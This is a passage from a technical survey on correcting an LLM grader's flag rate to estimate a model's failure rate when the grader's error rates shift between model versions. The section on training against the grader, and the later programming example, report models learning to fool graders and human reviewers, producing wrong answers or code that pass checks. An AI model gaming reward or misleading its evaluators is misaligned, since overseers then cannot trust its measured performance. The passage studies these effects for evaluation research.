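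Lee and colleagues justify the invariance assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same grader and prompting strategy on both sets of data. This keeps only the first factor in the sum constant. The grader would treat an identical output the same way, but the new model's failures could still be a different mixture of easy and hard cases. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results. In the example, this would recover the true 1%, although the sensitivity for short answers would be based on only 28 labelled failures.

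### Fisher consistency

A method is Fisher consistent if it gives exactly the right answer when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. Tasche argues that any quantification method should at least meet this requirement, because one that doesn't can stay wrong however much data the evaluator collects. The raw flag rate, for instance, isn't Fisher consistent.

Tasche proves that adjusted classify-and-count is Fisher consistent under label shift. The proof starts from the flag-rate equation, written with the grader's Se and Sp on the new model's outputs. Under label shift, these equal the old values, so the old values can be substituted. If J isn't zero, solving for φ then gives the estimator. The proof uses label shift only to justify this substitution, so the invariance assumption would also be enough.

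Fisher consistency doesn't limit how large the errors can be in a finite sample, and adjusted classify-and-count is Fisher consistent only under a particular kind of shift. Tasche gives an example of a broader kind under which the correction fails. In this kind, the ratio of each output's probability among failures to its probability among acceptable outputs stays the same, so the output remains equally strong evidence of failure. But ambiguous outputs may become more common in both classes, which would change the classifier's error rates. A maximum-likelihood method that uses this ratio for every output is still Fisher consistent, but it needs much more information than a yes-or-no verdict.

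Tasche also notes that under label shift the corrected rate should be the same whichever classifier is used, apart from sampling error. If two graders' corrected rates clearly differ, that suggests the assumption has failed for at least one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, since both graders might miss the same new failures.

### Five estimators and what they hold fixed

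Lee and colleagues compare the assumptions behind five ways of estimating the new rate. The table below applies the methods to the running example, in which the failure rate falls from 4% to 1%. Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.98 for both models, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error.

| Estimator | What it assumes | Estimate (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | The flag rate equals the failure rate | 2.88% |
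| Calibration only: reuse the old failure rate | The failure rate hasn't changed | 4.00% |
| Difference: add the old gap between failure rate and flag rate to the new flag rate | The gap hasn't changed | 1.36% |
| Conditional calibration: reuse the old failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs | P(true class \| verdict) hasn't changed | 2.29% |
| Misclassification-adjusted: Rogan–Gladen | P(verdict \| true class) hasn't changed | 1.00% |

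The difference estimator, which prediction-powered inference uses, has a small error because the grader is good. The error is (1 − J) times the change in the failure rate, or 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 percentage points. Conditional calibration, which reuses the grader's precision, captures only 57% of the fall in the failure rate.

Lee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the test data had a true failure rate of 50%, while the failure rate of the calibration data ranged from 25% to 75%. The grader (Se = 0.70, Sp = 0.90) and the sample sizes were the same as in their simulations of the confidence interval. Only the misclassification-adjusted estimator was unbiased across the whole range. With a calibration failure rate of 25%, these settings imply that the difference estimator would be 10 points too low on average and conditional calibration 16 points too low.

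The simulation used the same Se and Sp to generate the verdicts in both sets, so it confirms the algebra but offers no evidence that a real grader's error rates carry over from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues call their estimator unbiased under distribution shift, but they mean only a shift in the failure rate.

A different shift would reverse the ranking. Suppose the new model produces fewer of the outputs that the grader flags, but 65% of flagged outputs and 0.4% of unflagged ones still fail. If the flag rate is again 2.88%, the true failure rate is 2.29%. Conditional calibration gives this rate, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator still gives 1.0%. The grader's sensitivity has fallen to 0.82 and its specificity has risen to 0.99, but no one could detect these changes from the old labels and the new verdicts.

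### The ratio estimator

Many graders can give a score, such as a probability that the output fails, as well as a verdict. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, study a ratio estimator that works with either:

φ̂ = (mean score of new outputs − mean score of old passes) / (mean score of old failures − mean score of old passes)

If the grader scores a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, the mean score is p on the new outputs, 1 − Sp on old passes and Se on old failures, and the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The scores can also be probabilities. If old failures averaged 0.80, old passes 0.10 and the new outputs 0.107, the estimated failure rate is (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 1%.

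Vaz and colleagues prove that this estimator is Fisher consistent under a condition they call weak prior shift, provided that old failures and old passes have different mean scores. Weak prior shift requires the scores within each true class to have the same distribution in both sets of data. It is strictly weaker than label shift because the outputs may change. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is the same as the invariance assumption. For scores, the condition can fail even when every verdict is right. If the grader is more confident about the new model's failures than about the old ones, their mean score rises and the estimated failure rate is too high.

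In experiments on five data sets, each with 300 labelled items, Vaz and colleagues found that estimators based on probabilities beat those based on yes-or-no labels in almost every setting. They created the shift by sampling different proportions of each class from the same data, so label shift was guaranteed here too.

Scores also make it possible to test the assumption without new labels. Under weak prior shift, the distribution of scores on the new outputs must be a mixture of the distributions for old failures and old passes. Vaz and colleagues propose a test that measures how far the distribution of new scores is from the closest such mixture. Yes-or-no verdicts don't allow this, because any flag rate between 1 − Sp and Se fits some mixture.

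The test can miss serious violations. Vaz and colleagues describe a case in which the new negatives score exactly like the old positives. The new data then look like a pure sample of positives, so the test detects no violation and the estimated share of positives is 100%. The opposite case is more dangerous for an evaluator. If the new model's failures score exactly like the old model's acceptable outputs, and its acceptable outputs score as before, the test again detects no violation and the estimated failure rate is zero.

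## Why might a new model's failures look different to the grader?

A grader's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is, so a new model can change it even if the grader stays the same.

### Blunt and subtle failures

Suppose an assistant's failures come in two kinds. Blunt failures, such as quoting a refund policy that doesn't exist, are easy to spot, and the grader catches 98% of them. Subtle failures, such as quoting a real policy but leaving out an exception that applies to the customer, are harder, and the grader catches 50%. If w is the share of failures that are blunt,

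Se = 0.98·w + 0.50·(1 − w)

Five in six of the old model's failures were blunt, which gives the sensitivity of 0.90 in the running example. If only one in four of the new model's failures is blunt, sensitivity is 0.62:

| Per 10,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt failures | 333 | 25 |
| Subtle failures | 67 | 75 |
| All failures | 400 | 100 |
| Failures the grader flags | 360 | 62 |
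| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The new model has almost none of the old model's blunt failures but still has all of its subtle ones. If the grader's specificity is still 0.98, correcting with its old sensitivity and specificity gives a failure rate of 0.68% when the true rate is 1%. Labeling more of the old model's outputs wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the grader's sensitivity on that model is 0.90.

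Real graders catch some kinds of failure much more often than others. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested graders that check a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation. They built about 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the clean one, where guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the grader scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

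The version that did best on these pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean notes, so it barely detected omissions. On a separate set of texts in which physicians had marked wrong statements, it caught 51% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a new note-writing model invented fewer facts but left out just as many, this grader's overall sensitivity would drop.

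*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Its graders were good at detecting wrong doses, units, codes and patient identifiers, with scores of 0.83 to 0.93 on a scale where zero means no discrimination. They were worse at detecting missing steps and misused evidence, with scores of 0.45 to 0.74.

Both papers relied on planted errors, which are an easy way to collect rare failures but may not resemble real ones. When Fox and colleagues ran their graders on notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds they had set on planted errors carried over.

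### Does the class cause the features?

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against using a classifier's measured true-positive and false-positive rates to predict its performance when class frequencies change. They argued that such predictions are unreliable if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates, as blunt and subtle failures can, or if the class depends causally on the features. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that these concerns apply mainly to one of two general types of domain, and that the rates can be expected to hold in real domains of the other type.

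*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a related reason for assuming label shift: in many domains the class causes the features, as an illness causes its symptoms. But an output usually fails because of what it contains, so the features determine the class. "Failure" also covers many unrelated faults that a new model can gain or lose separately.

Some failures are more like an illness because they have a single technical cause. Suppose the assistant invents a refund policy whenever its document search returns nothing. If an update makes that happen a quarter as often, these failures will also be a quarter as common, and they should look much like the old ones.

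### Acceptable outputs change too

Specificity is also an average over acceptable outputs. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of plain answers and 6% of answers that are long, hedged or unusually formatted. If a fifth of the old model's acceptable answers were in the second group, the false-flag rate was 2% and specificity was 0.98. If half of the new model's acceptable answers are in that group, the false-flag rate rises to 3.5% and specificity falls to 0.965.

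If the grader's specificity fell by 1.5 points while its sensitivity stayed at 0.90, it would flag 4.4% of the new outputs at a true failure rate of 1%, and the corrected rate would be 2.7%. This drop distorts the corrected rate more than the 28-point drop in sensitivity did, because nearly every output is acceptable.

Unfamiliar formats cause false flags even in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that graders occasionally flagged correct solutions to competition problems for using uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that use hand-written rules to compare a model's answer with the correct one. These programs can reject "3 hours" when the expected answer is "180 minutes". On the hardest of four sets of mathematics problems, they passed only 78% of correct answers,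 a specificity of 0.78.

Wording that has nothing to do with quality can also affect verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to choose the safer of two responses that differed only in an apology at the start of one. Most favoured the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. In more realistic comparisons between two models' responses, adding an apology changed the win rate by more than ten percentage points for five of the 11 graders. Longer wording with the same meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points, so length may matter less than people often assume.

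Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that a grader may agree with human labels for the wrong reason. If most safe responses in the calibration set contain an apology, the grader could score well just by detecting apologies. Its sensitivity and specificity would then depend on the old model's habit of apologising when refusing. The grader would wrongly flag more safe responses from a new model that refused without apologising, and miss more failures from one that apologised and then complied.

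### Training against the grader

Developers can also change the mix of failures by using the grader during development. They may train the model with the grader's verdicts as the reward, fix the problems they find in flagged outputs, or release the candidate version with the lowest flag rate. These practices tend to remove the failures the grader can detect and leave the rest.

Suppose training removes a share r of the failures that the grader would catch and none of those it would miss. Out of all the old failures, a fraction Se(1 − r) remains that the grader catches and a fraction 1 − Se that it misses, which add up to 1 − r·Se. The new sensitivity is therefore

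Se_new = Se(1 − r) / (1 − r·Se)

and the failure rate falls from φ to φ(1 − r·Se).

Suppose the old model fails on 400 of 10,000 outputs, and the grader catches 360 of those failures and misses 40. With r = 0.90, training removes 324 of the 360 and leaves 76 failures, of which the grader catches 36. The failure rate falls from 4% to 0.76%, and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 36/76, or 0.47. The correction still uses the old sensitivity of 0.90, so it gives a failure rate of about 0.39%.

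In practice, training would probably also affect the failures that the grader misses. If it removes a share s of them,

Se_new = Se(1 − r) / [Se(1 − r) + (1 − Se)(1 − s)]

When s equals r, training thins out both groups equally and sensitivity doesn't change. Training can also make matters worse by turning failures that the grader catches into failures that it misses. The table compares these possibilities, with 36 caught failures left in every case:

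| What happens to missed failures | Number left | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training removes 90% | 4 | 0.40% | 0.90 | 0.40% |
| Training removes half | 20 | 0.56% | 0.64 | 0.40% |
| Training removes none | 40 | 0.76% | 0.47 | 0.39% |
| Training removes none, and a quarter of the 324 "fixed" failures return in a form the grader misses | 121 | 1.57% | 0.23 | 0.37% |

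The true failure rate is nearly four times as high in the last row as in the first, but the corrected rate is slightly lower. The grader flags between 233 and 235 outputs in every row, so we can't tell from its verdicts which row is the real one.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce failures that the grader passes. Huang and colleagues used language models as graders in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. In some runs, the model learned to produce patterns that the grader wrongly accepted, so its rewards rose above what a stronger grader, GPT-4o, would have given. Some graders that were more accurate on labelled answers before training were easier to fool during it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, describes a case in which much of a model's gain in reward disappeared after its responses were reworded.

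Human reviewers may be vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories, using a reward that imitated human approval. Reviewers with three minutes per question approved 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training, so their sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.35. The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

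ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes this result. During training, the model was given stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the system that set the rewards wasn't given the stories. The model could therefore only learn to sound convincing, since it usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it.

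The critics fixed these flaws and switched to a newer model in one of the settings. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward. The critics didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, so the size of the effect under ordinary training is uncertain.

### Shared errors and weaker graders

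To limit selection, an evaluator could assess the new model with a grader that played no part in its development. This helps only if the new grader makes different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper kind of grader. Three language models graded the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. This may be because the wording of the criteria led all the graders to an answer that the human labellers had rejected.

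A grader can share errors with the model it assesses as well as with other graders. If both have learned the same outdated refund law, the model will misstate the law and the grader will pass the answer. An upgrade can make such failures more or less common, especially if the company switches to a model from the grader's own family. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also list "self-enhancement bias", a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs, among the known weaknesses of language-model graders.

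A new model may also be more capable than its grader. Its remaining failures will then tend to be on problems the grader can't solve either, which lowers sensitivity. The model will also solve some problems the grader gets wrong, and the grader may flag those correct answers as failures, which lowers specificity. Even the rule-based programs in Huang and colleagues' study rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems with more complex answers.

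Newer models' training data also tends to cover more recent events. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 safety graders on 194 user requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, around the time the graders' training data ended. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the graders' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06, or about 10%. Without such explanations, a grader may misjudge a new model's outputs because they mention things that weren't in the grader's training data.

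### Changes to the grader or the standard

In all the cases so far, the grader would still give the same verdict on the same output, and human reviewers would still give it the same label. The new model simply produces different outputs. Se and Sp can also change because someone updates the grader, rewrites its instructions or redefines failure. The evaluator can measure the effect of these changes on the old outputs:

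| Cause | What changes | Can the old outputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of failures, whether or not selection caused it | The new model's failures | No |
| New style of acceptable outputs | The new model's acceptable outputs | No |
| New model that shares the grader's errors or is more capable than the grader | Either or both | No |
| New grader version, instructions or threshold | Verdicts on the same outputs | Yes, by grading them again |
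| New standard of failure | Human labels on the same outputs | Yes, by labelling them again |

Researchers call a change in the standard "concept shift", because the same output now belongs to a different class. Suppose the new model fails 1% of the time under the old standard, and another 1% of its outputs count as failures under a stricter one. If the grader still applies the old standard, it will flag the same 288 outputs as before, and the corrected rate will still be 1% although the true rate is now 2%. The grader's sensitivity will have fallen to 0.46, because it flags 90 of the 100 original failures but only two of the 100 new ones.

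Rewriting the grader's instructions may not solve this. Alloula and colleagues gave safety graders definitions of "unsafe" that differed from the usual ones, and found that the graders mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* reports a review of 40 "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the grader acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient's record but applied a more lenient standard and still called the case safe.

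Changing the correction formula isn't a general solution either. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested six ways of estimating class frequencies and found none robust to every kind of shift they simulated. They also note that most earlier experiments, such as those of Vaz and colleagues, tested only label shift, so good results for adjusted classify-and-count there are little evidence of how well it works on a new mix of failures.

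### When the old rates should hold

Lee and colleagues accept the invariance assumption because they keep the same grader and prompt. This does rule out one common reason the assumption can fail. Other researchers also make this assumption. Collot and colleagues, for example, use a single sensitivity and specificity for both models when they compare two.

The assumption is safest when the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct, which is Fiedler's condition for reusing error rates. Selection would still be a risk if the grader caught blunt and subtle failures equally often, because training could remove the failures of each kind that the grader catches.

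Objective checks come closest to meeting this condition, at least for sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues' rule-based programs passed an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, and a persuasive tone can't influence a program that only compares final answers. The programs' specificity still depended on how models wrote their answers. A stricter format, such as a single letter for a multiple-choice question, makes this problem less likely.

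Objective checks can also be incomplete. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward depended on passing two simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' own tests but were partly wrong.

The old rates should also hold after an update that doesn't affect the behaviour being assessed. For example, making the assistant faster shouldn't change its answers about refunds, as long as users keep asking the same sorts of questions. The failure rate shouldn't change much either, so the correction is mainly a check that nothing has gone wrong. The old rates are more useful after an update that reduces every kind of failure in the same proportion, like the repair to the document search.

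Small updates are less risky than large ones, even when training selectively removes failures that the grader catches. If training removes 10% of those failures and none of the others, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and the true failure rate falls from 4% to 3.64%. Correcting with the old sensitivity gives 3.60%. But the effect accumulates if the evaluator keeps using the same labels. After ten such updates, sensitivity would be 0.76, although no single update would have lowered it by more than two percentage points.

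## How large is the error when the assumption fails?

A grader's sensitivity and specificity will rarely be exactly the same on two models. The flag-rate equation shows how much error a given mismatch causes, and the error depends heavily on the failure rate. When 1% of outputs fail, a one-percentage-point change in specificity can distort the corrected rate more than a drop in sensitivity to zero.

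### The error formula

Let Se, Sp and J be the old values, and let ΔSe and ΔSp be the changes in sensitivity and specificity, new minus old. The flag rate on the new model's outputs is

p = φ·(Se + ΔSe) + (1 − φ)·(1 − Sp − ΔSp)

Multiplying out and collecting the old values gives

p = (1 − Sp) + J·φ + φ·ΔSe − (1 − φ)·ΔSp

The first two terms are the flag rate that the old error rates predict. The last two are a surplus (or, if negative, a shortfall) of flags that the old rates can't explain. Call it δ:

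δ = φ·ΔSe − (1 − φ)·ΔSp

The Rogan–Gladen estimator subtracts 1 − Sp from the flag rate and divides by J, which leaves φ̂ = φ + δ/J. The error is therefore

φ̂ − φ = [φ·ΔSe − (1 − φ)·ΔSp] / J

This is the large-sample error, which remains when there is enough data to ignore chance.

Fiedler derives the same formula with correct outputs as the positive class:

error in accuracy = [θ·Δq₁ − (1 − θ)·Δq₀] / J

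Here θ = 1 − φ is accuracy. With failure as the positive class, q₁ is specificity and q₀ is sensitivity. The signs are reversed because overstating accuracy means understating the failure rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) applies the result to successive versions of AI agents and writes the error as δ/J.

If neither error rate changes, δ is zero however much the failure rate changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on graders' scores, tested this favourable case by changing only how common each class was. The Rogan–Gladen estimator's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method was off by 14 points when the positive class made up 30% or 70% of the calibration set.

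### Amplification, weighting and cancellation

Dividing by J magnifies any surplus or shortfall of flags, just as it magnifies sampling error. In the running example, 99 unexplained flags add 112.5 nonexistent failures to the estimate. They would add 225 if J were 0.44 and 990 if it were 0.10. The evaluator divides by the old J, so the old value determines the magnification even if the grader has become much better at judging the new model's outputs.

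The change in sensitivity is weighted by φ, the share of outputs that fail, and the change in specificity by 1 − φ, the share that don't, so the two have equal weight only when half of all outputs fail.

Because the two terms are subtracted, the errors partly cancel when sensitivity and specificity move in the same direction. Suppose 30% of the new model's outputs fail, and its outputs are harder to judge, so sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.85 and specificity from 0.98 to 0.96. The grader then misses failures in an extra 1.5% of all outputs and wrongly flags an extra 1.4%. Correcting with the old sensitivity and specificity gives a failure rate of 29.9%, almost exactly the true 30%.

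The errors add up if the grader becomes more likely to flag any output, good or bad. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96, the corrected rate would be 33.3%. A new style that makes the grader flag more of both good and bad outputs can therefore cause a larger error than one that makes it worse at telling them apart.

A stable J doesn't guarantee a small error either. If sensitivity rises by two points and specificity falls by two, J stays at 0.88, but δ is two points at every failure rate and the corrected rate is 2.3 points too high. Fiedler proposes using the difference in J between two models as a warning sign. According to Fiedler, the confidence interval for that difference must include zero before the grader's error rates on one model can be applied to another, but this condition is not sufficient.

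### Why specificity dominates when failures are rare

In the running example, the new model fails on 100 of 10,000 outputs, and the grader would flag 288 outputs at its old error rates. Suppose the grader's sensitivity on the new model is only 0.60. It then catches 60 failures instead of 90 and flags 258 outputs in total. The corrected rate is (0.0258 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 0.66%. The grader misses four times as many failures as the evaluator thinks (40 instead of 10), but the estimate is only about a third of a percentage point below the true 1%.

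Now suppose sensitivity is unchanged and specificity drops from 0.98 to 0.97. The grader wrongly flags 297 acceptable outputs instead of 198, so there are 387 flags and the corrected rate is 2.1%, more than double the true rate. If specificity rises to 0.99 instead, there are 189 flags, fewer than the 200 expected at the old specificity for a model that never fails. The corrected rate is then −0.1%, which an evaluator would normally report as zero.

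The same changes have very different effects on a model that fails 30% of the time:

| Grader on the new model | Corrected rate (truth: 1%) | Corrected rate (truth: 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rates still hold | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.66% | 19.8% |
| Specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97 | 2.1% | 30.8% |
| Specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.1%, reported as 0% | 29.2% |

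At a failure rate of 1%, there are 99 acceptable outputs for every failure, so one point of specificity has the same effect as 99 points of sensitivity. Even if the grader caught no failures, the corrected rate would fall by 1.02 points, less than the 1.13 points from the one-point rise in specificity. At a failure rate of 30%, one point of specificity has the same effect as 2.3 points of sensitivity. Sensitivity also has more room to change in this example, because the grader's specificity is already close to 1. The drop in sensitivity to 0.60 lowers the corrected rate by more than ten points.

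Dividing the error by φ gives the proportional error:

(φ̂ − φ) / φ = [ΔSe − ((1 − φ)/φ)·ΔSp] / J

The sensitivity term doesn't depend on the failure rate. A 0.30 fall in sensitivity makes the corrected rate 34% too low whether 1% or 30% of outputs fail. The specificity term grows as failures become rarer. If specificity falls by one percentage point, the corrected rate is too high, and the excess is about 10% of the true rate when 10% of outputs fail, 113% when 1% fail and more than 1,100% when 0.1% fail.

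Uncorrected rates have a similar weakness. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) finds that the gap between the observed and true rates depends mostly on specificity when prevalence is very low, and on sensitivity when it is very high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of all flags are false. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the raw rate is 90% too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its graders mainly to avoid false flags, and treats unexpected rises in the measured rate as suspect until staff have checked them.

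Specificity also matters most when there are more than two classes and most outputs are acceptable. In the earlier three-class example, 2% of outputs were severe failures and the grader marked 1% of true passes as severe. If it marked 2% of the new model's true passes as severe, and the extra percentage point came from outputs it would otherwise have correctly marked as passes, the corrected share of severe failures would be 3.2%.

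An evaluator doesn't know ΔSe or ΔSp, but one who can bound both can use the formula to bound the failure rate. When failures are rare, a tight bound on ΔSp narrows the range of possible failure rates far more than a tight bound on ΔSe does.

### When correcting makes the estimate worse

The raw flag rate has an error of its own, so the corrected rate can be wrong and still be an improvement. With the old error rates, the raw rate would be off by B, the false flags minus the missed failures, which is 1.88 points in the running example. Changes in the grader's error rates add δ to this, so the raw error is B + δ and the corrected error is δ/J. Correcting does harm when

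|δ| / J > |B + δ|

The table applies this to a failure rate of 1%, with sensitivity fixed at 0.90. Corrected rates below zero are left as they are.

| Specificity on the new model | Raw flag rate | Raw error (points) | Corrected error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 3.87% | +2.87 | +1.13 |
| 0.980 | 2.88% | +1.88 | 0 |
| 0.985 | 2.39% | +1.39 | −0.56 |
| 0.990 | 1.89% | +0.89 | −1.13 |
| 1.000 | 0.90% | −0.10 | −2.25 |

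At a specificity of 0.99, the raw count is closer to the truth than the corrected one. The grader wrongly flags 99 outputs, and the raw count includes them all as failures. It also leaves out the ten failures that the grader misses, so its net error is 89 outputs, or 0.89 points. The correction allows for about 200 false flags, roughly 100 too many. Dividing the exact shortfall of 99 flags by 0.88 gives an error of 1.13 points. Reporting zero instead of the negative corrected rate reduces that error to 1.00 point, which is still larger than the raw count's error.

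When B is positive, as it is for rare failures with this grader, the condition for harm becomes

δ < −B·J / (1 + J) or δ > B·J / (1 − J)

In the example, correcting does harm if the shortfall is more than 0.88 points or the surplus is more than 13.8 points. Specificity only has to rise from 0.98 to 0.989 to reach the first limit, but it would have to fall to about 0.84 to reach the second. The correction is therefore more likely to do harm when the grader makes fewer false flags on the new model, because it then subtracts errors that the grader no longer makes.

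At a failure rate of 30%, B is −1.6 points, so the raw count is now too low and the correction raises it to allow for missed failures. If sensitivity on the new model is 0.93 instead of 0.90, the raw count is 0.7 points too low and the corrected rate is 1.0 point too high. At the crossing point of 16.7%, where the raw count would be exactly right under the old rates, any non-zero δ makes the corrected rate less accurate than the raw count.

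Dobi and colleagues, who estimate error rates on current content, report the uncorrected rate by default. They correct it when the estimated false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect. This rule offers less protection with old error rates, because the false flags that make a correction necessary also make it sensitive to a small change in specificity. In the running example, the false-flag rate is about 70% of the flag rate.

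Another option is to report the corrected rate as a secondary result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within agreed limits while pursuing a goal, calculates the corrected rate using error rates from a pilot audit and restricts it to between 0 and 1. It reports this rate as a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are a count of mechanically verified violations and an estimate that adds the grader's uncorrected flags. Readers are therefore less likely to mistake a negative corrected rate that was set to 0 for evidence that there were no violations.

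A negative rate can also come from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits recommendations for items that may not exist in a catalogue. Three of its four corrected rates for MovieLens, a film catalogue, fell below zero, and one of the grader's two error rates for MovieLens was based on only three labelled examples. More labels would help with that problem, but not with a true difference between the models.

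### More data around the wrong value

Each term in the variance formula shrinks as its sample grows. None contains ΔSe or ΔSp, so the confidence interval narrows around φ + δ/J instead of φ.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and specificity on the new model is 0.97. If the evaluator corrects with the old value of 0.98, the estimates centre on 2.1%. The table starts with the sample sizes used earlier: 10,000 graded outputs, 200 labelled failures and 500 labelled passes from the old model. The last column gives roughly how often such intervals would contain the true rate.

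| Amount of data | Typical 95% interval | Intervals containing the true 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 0.7% to 3.6% | About 66% |
| Four times as much | 1.4% to 2.8% | About 13% |
| Ten times as much | 1.7% to 2.6% | Less than 1% |

With the smallest samples, the interval often includes the true failure rate, but only because it is wide. More old labels narrow the interval by making the estimate of the old specificity more precise, but they don't correct that estimate for the new model. Edwards and colleagues therefore require sensitivity and specificity to be "transportable to the main study", and Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, points out that keeping the grader's version fixed doesn't make its measured performance transportable.

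### Comparing the old and new models

Often the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the new model fails less often than the old one. Crayton, who studies comparisons between prompts rather than models, writes the error of a raw comparison as the difference between two net biases, where a net bias is the false flags minus the missed failures. The net biases differ even if the grader's error rates are the same for both models, because the models fail at different rates.

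Let D be the true change in the failure rate, new minus old. The change in the flag rate is

p_new − p_old = J·D + δ

and correcting both models with the old error rates divides this by J:

φ̂_new − φ̂_old = D + δ/J

The old model's estimated failure rate is right because the grader's sensitivity and specificity were measured on that model, so the whole error comes from the new model's estimate. If the grader's specificity on the new model is 0.97, the estimated fall in failure rate is 1.9 percentage points instead of the true 3.0. With 10,000 graded outputs from each model, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the interval excludes the true fall.

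The new model still looks better in that example because the true difference is large. Suppose instead that it fails 3.5% of the time, an improvement of half a point, and specificity is again 0.97. The flag rate rises from 5.52% to 6.05%, so the new model appears 0.5 points worse before correction and 0.6 points worse after it. Dividing by a J that is positive and below 1 enlarges a difference without changing its sign, so a shared correction can't fix a comparison that favors the wrong model.

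According to Li, such a reversal occurs when δ has the opposite sign to D and |δ| exceeds J·|D|. Close comparisons are therefore the easiest to get wrong. For an improvement of half a point, a surplus of 0.44 points is enough, which corresponds to specificity falling from 0.98 to about 0.975. For an improvement of three points, specificity would have to fall to about 0.953.

If δ has the same sign as D, it offsets some of the shrinkage by J in the raw comparison, so correcting can make the estimate less accurate even when δ is small. In the comparison between failure rates of 4% and 1%, a specificity of 0.982 on the new model gives a raw fall of 2.84 points, which is slightly closer to the true 3.0 than the corrected fall of 3.23. If δ has the opposite sign, it adds to the error from shrinkage, and correcting makes the estimate less accurate only when δ is large enough to reverse the sign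 of the raw difference.

Li's simulations show the same asymmetry. Li gave six simulated agents of different ability the same 250 tasks and corrected each agent's result with the grader's error rates on the next weaker or stronger agent. When the grader's accuracy depended only on the task and the outcome, correcting increased the average comparison error by 10% to 17% because it magnified chance errors. When the grader missed more of the stronger agents' failures, which made those agents look even better, correcting increased the error by 57%. When it missed fewer, the corrected and raw errors were almost equal. In Li's tests on real coding agents, correcting with the grader's error rates on the previous version was worse than not correcting in 59 of 60 comparisons.

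Choosing another formula doesn't avoid the division by J. Fiedler considers estimators that start from the old failure rate and add a multiple λ of the change in the flag rate:

φ̂_new = φ_old + λ·(p_new − p_old)

If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the flag rate changes by J·D, so only λ = 1/J recovers the true difference D whatever its size. This choice gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The difference estimator sets λ to 1, which doesn't magnify δ but understates D. Without labels from the new model, the evaluator has to accept either a magnified δ or an understated D.

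### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five percentage points. For each model, the grader's sensitivity equaled its specificity, but both were higher for one model than for the other. Fiedler compared the raw difference with several corrected differences, including one from a Rogan–Gladen correction that applied the grader's error rates on one model to both.

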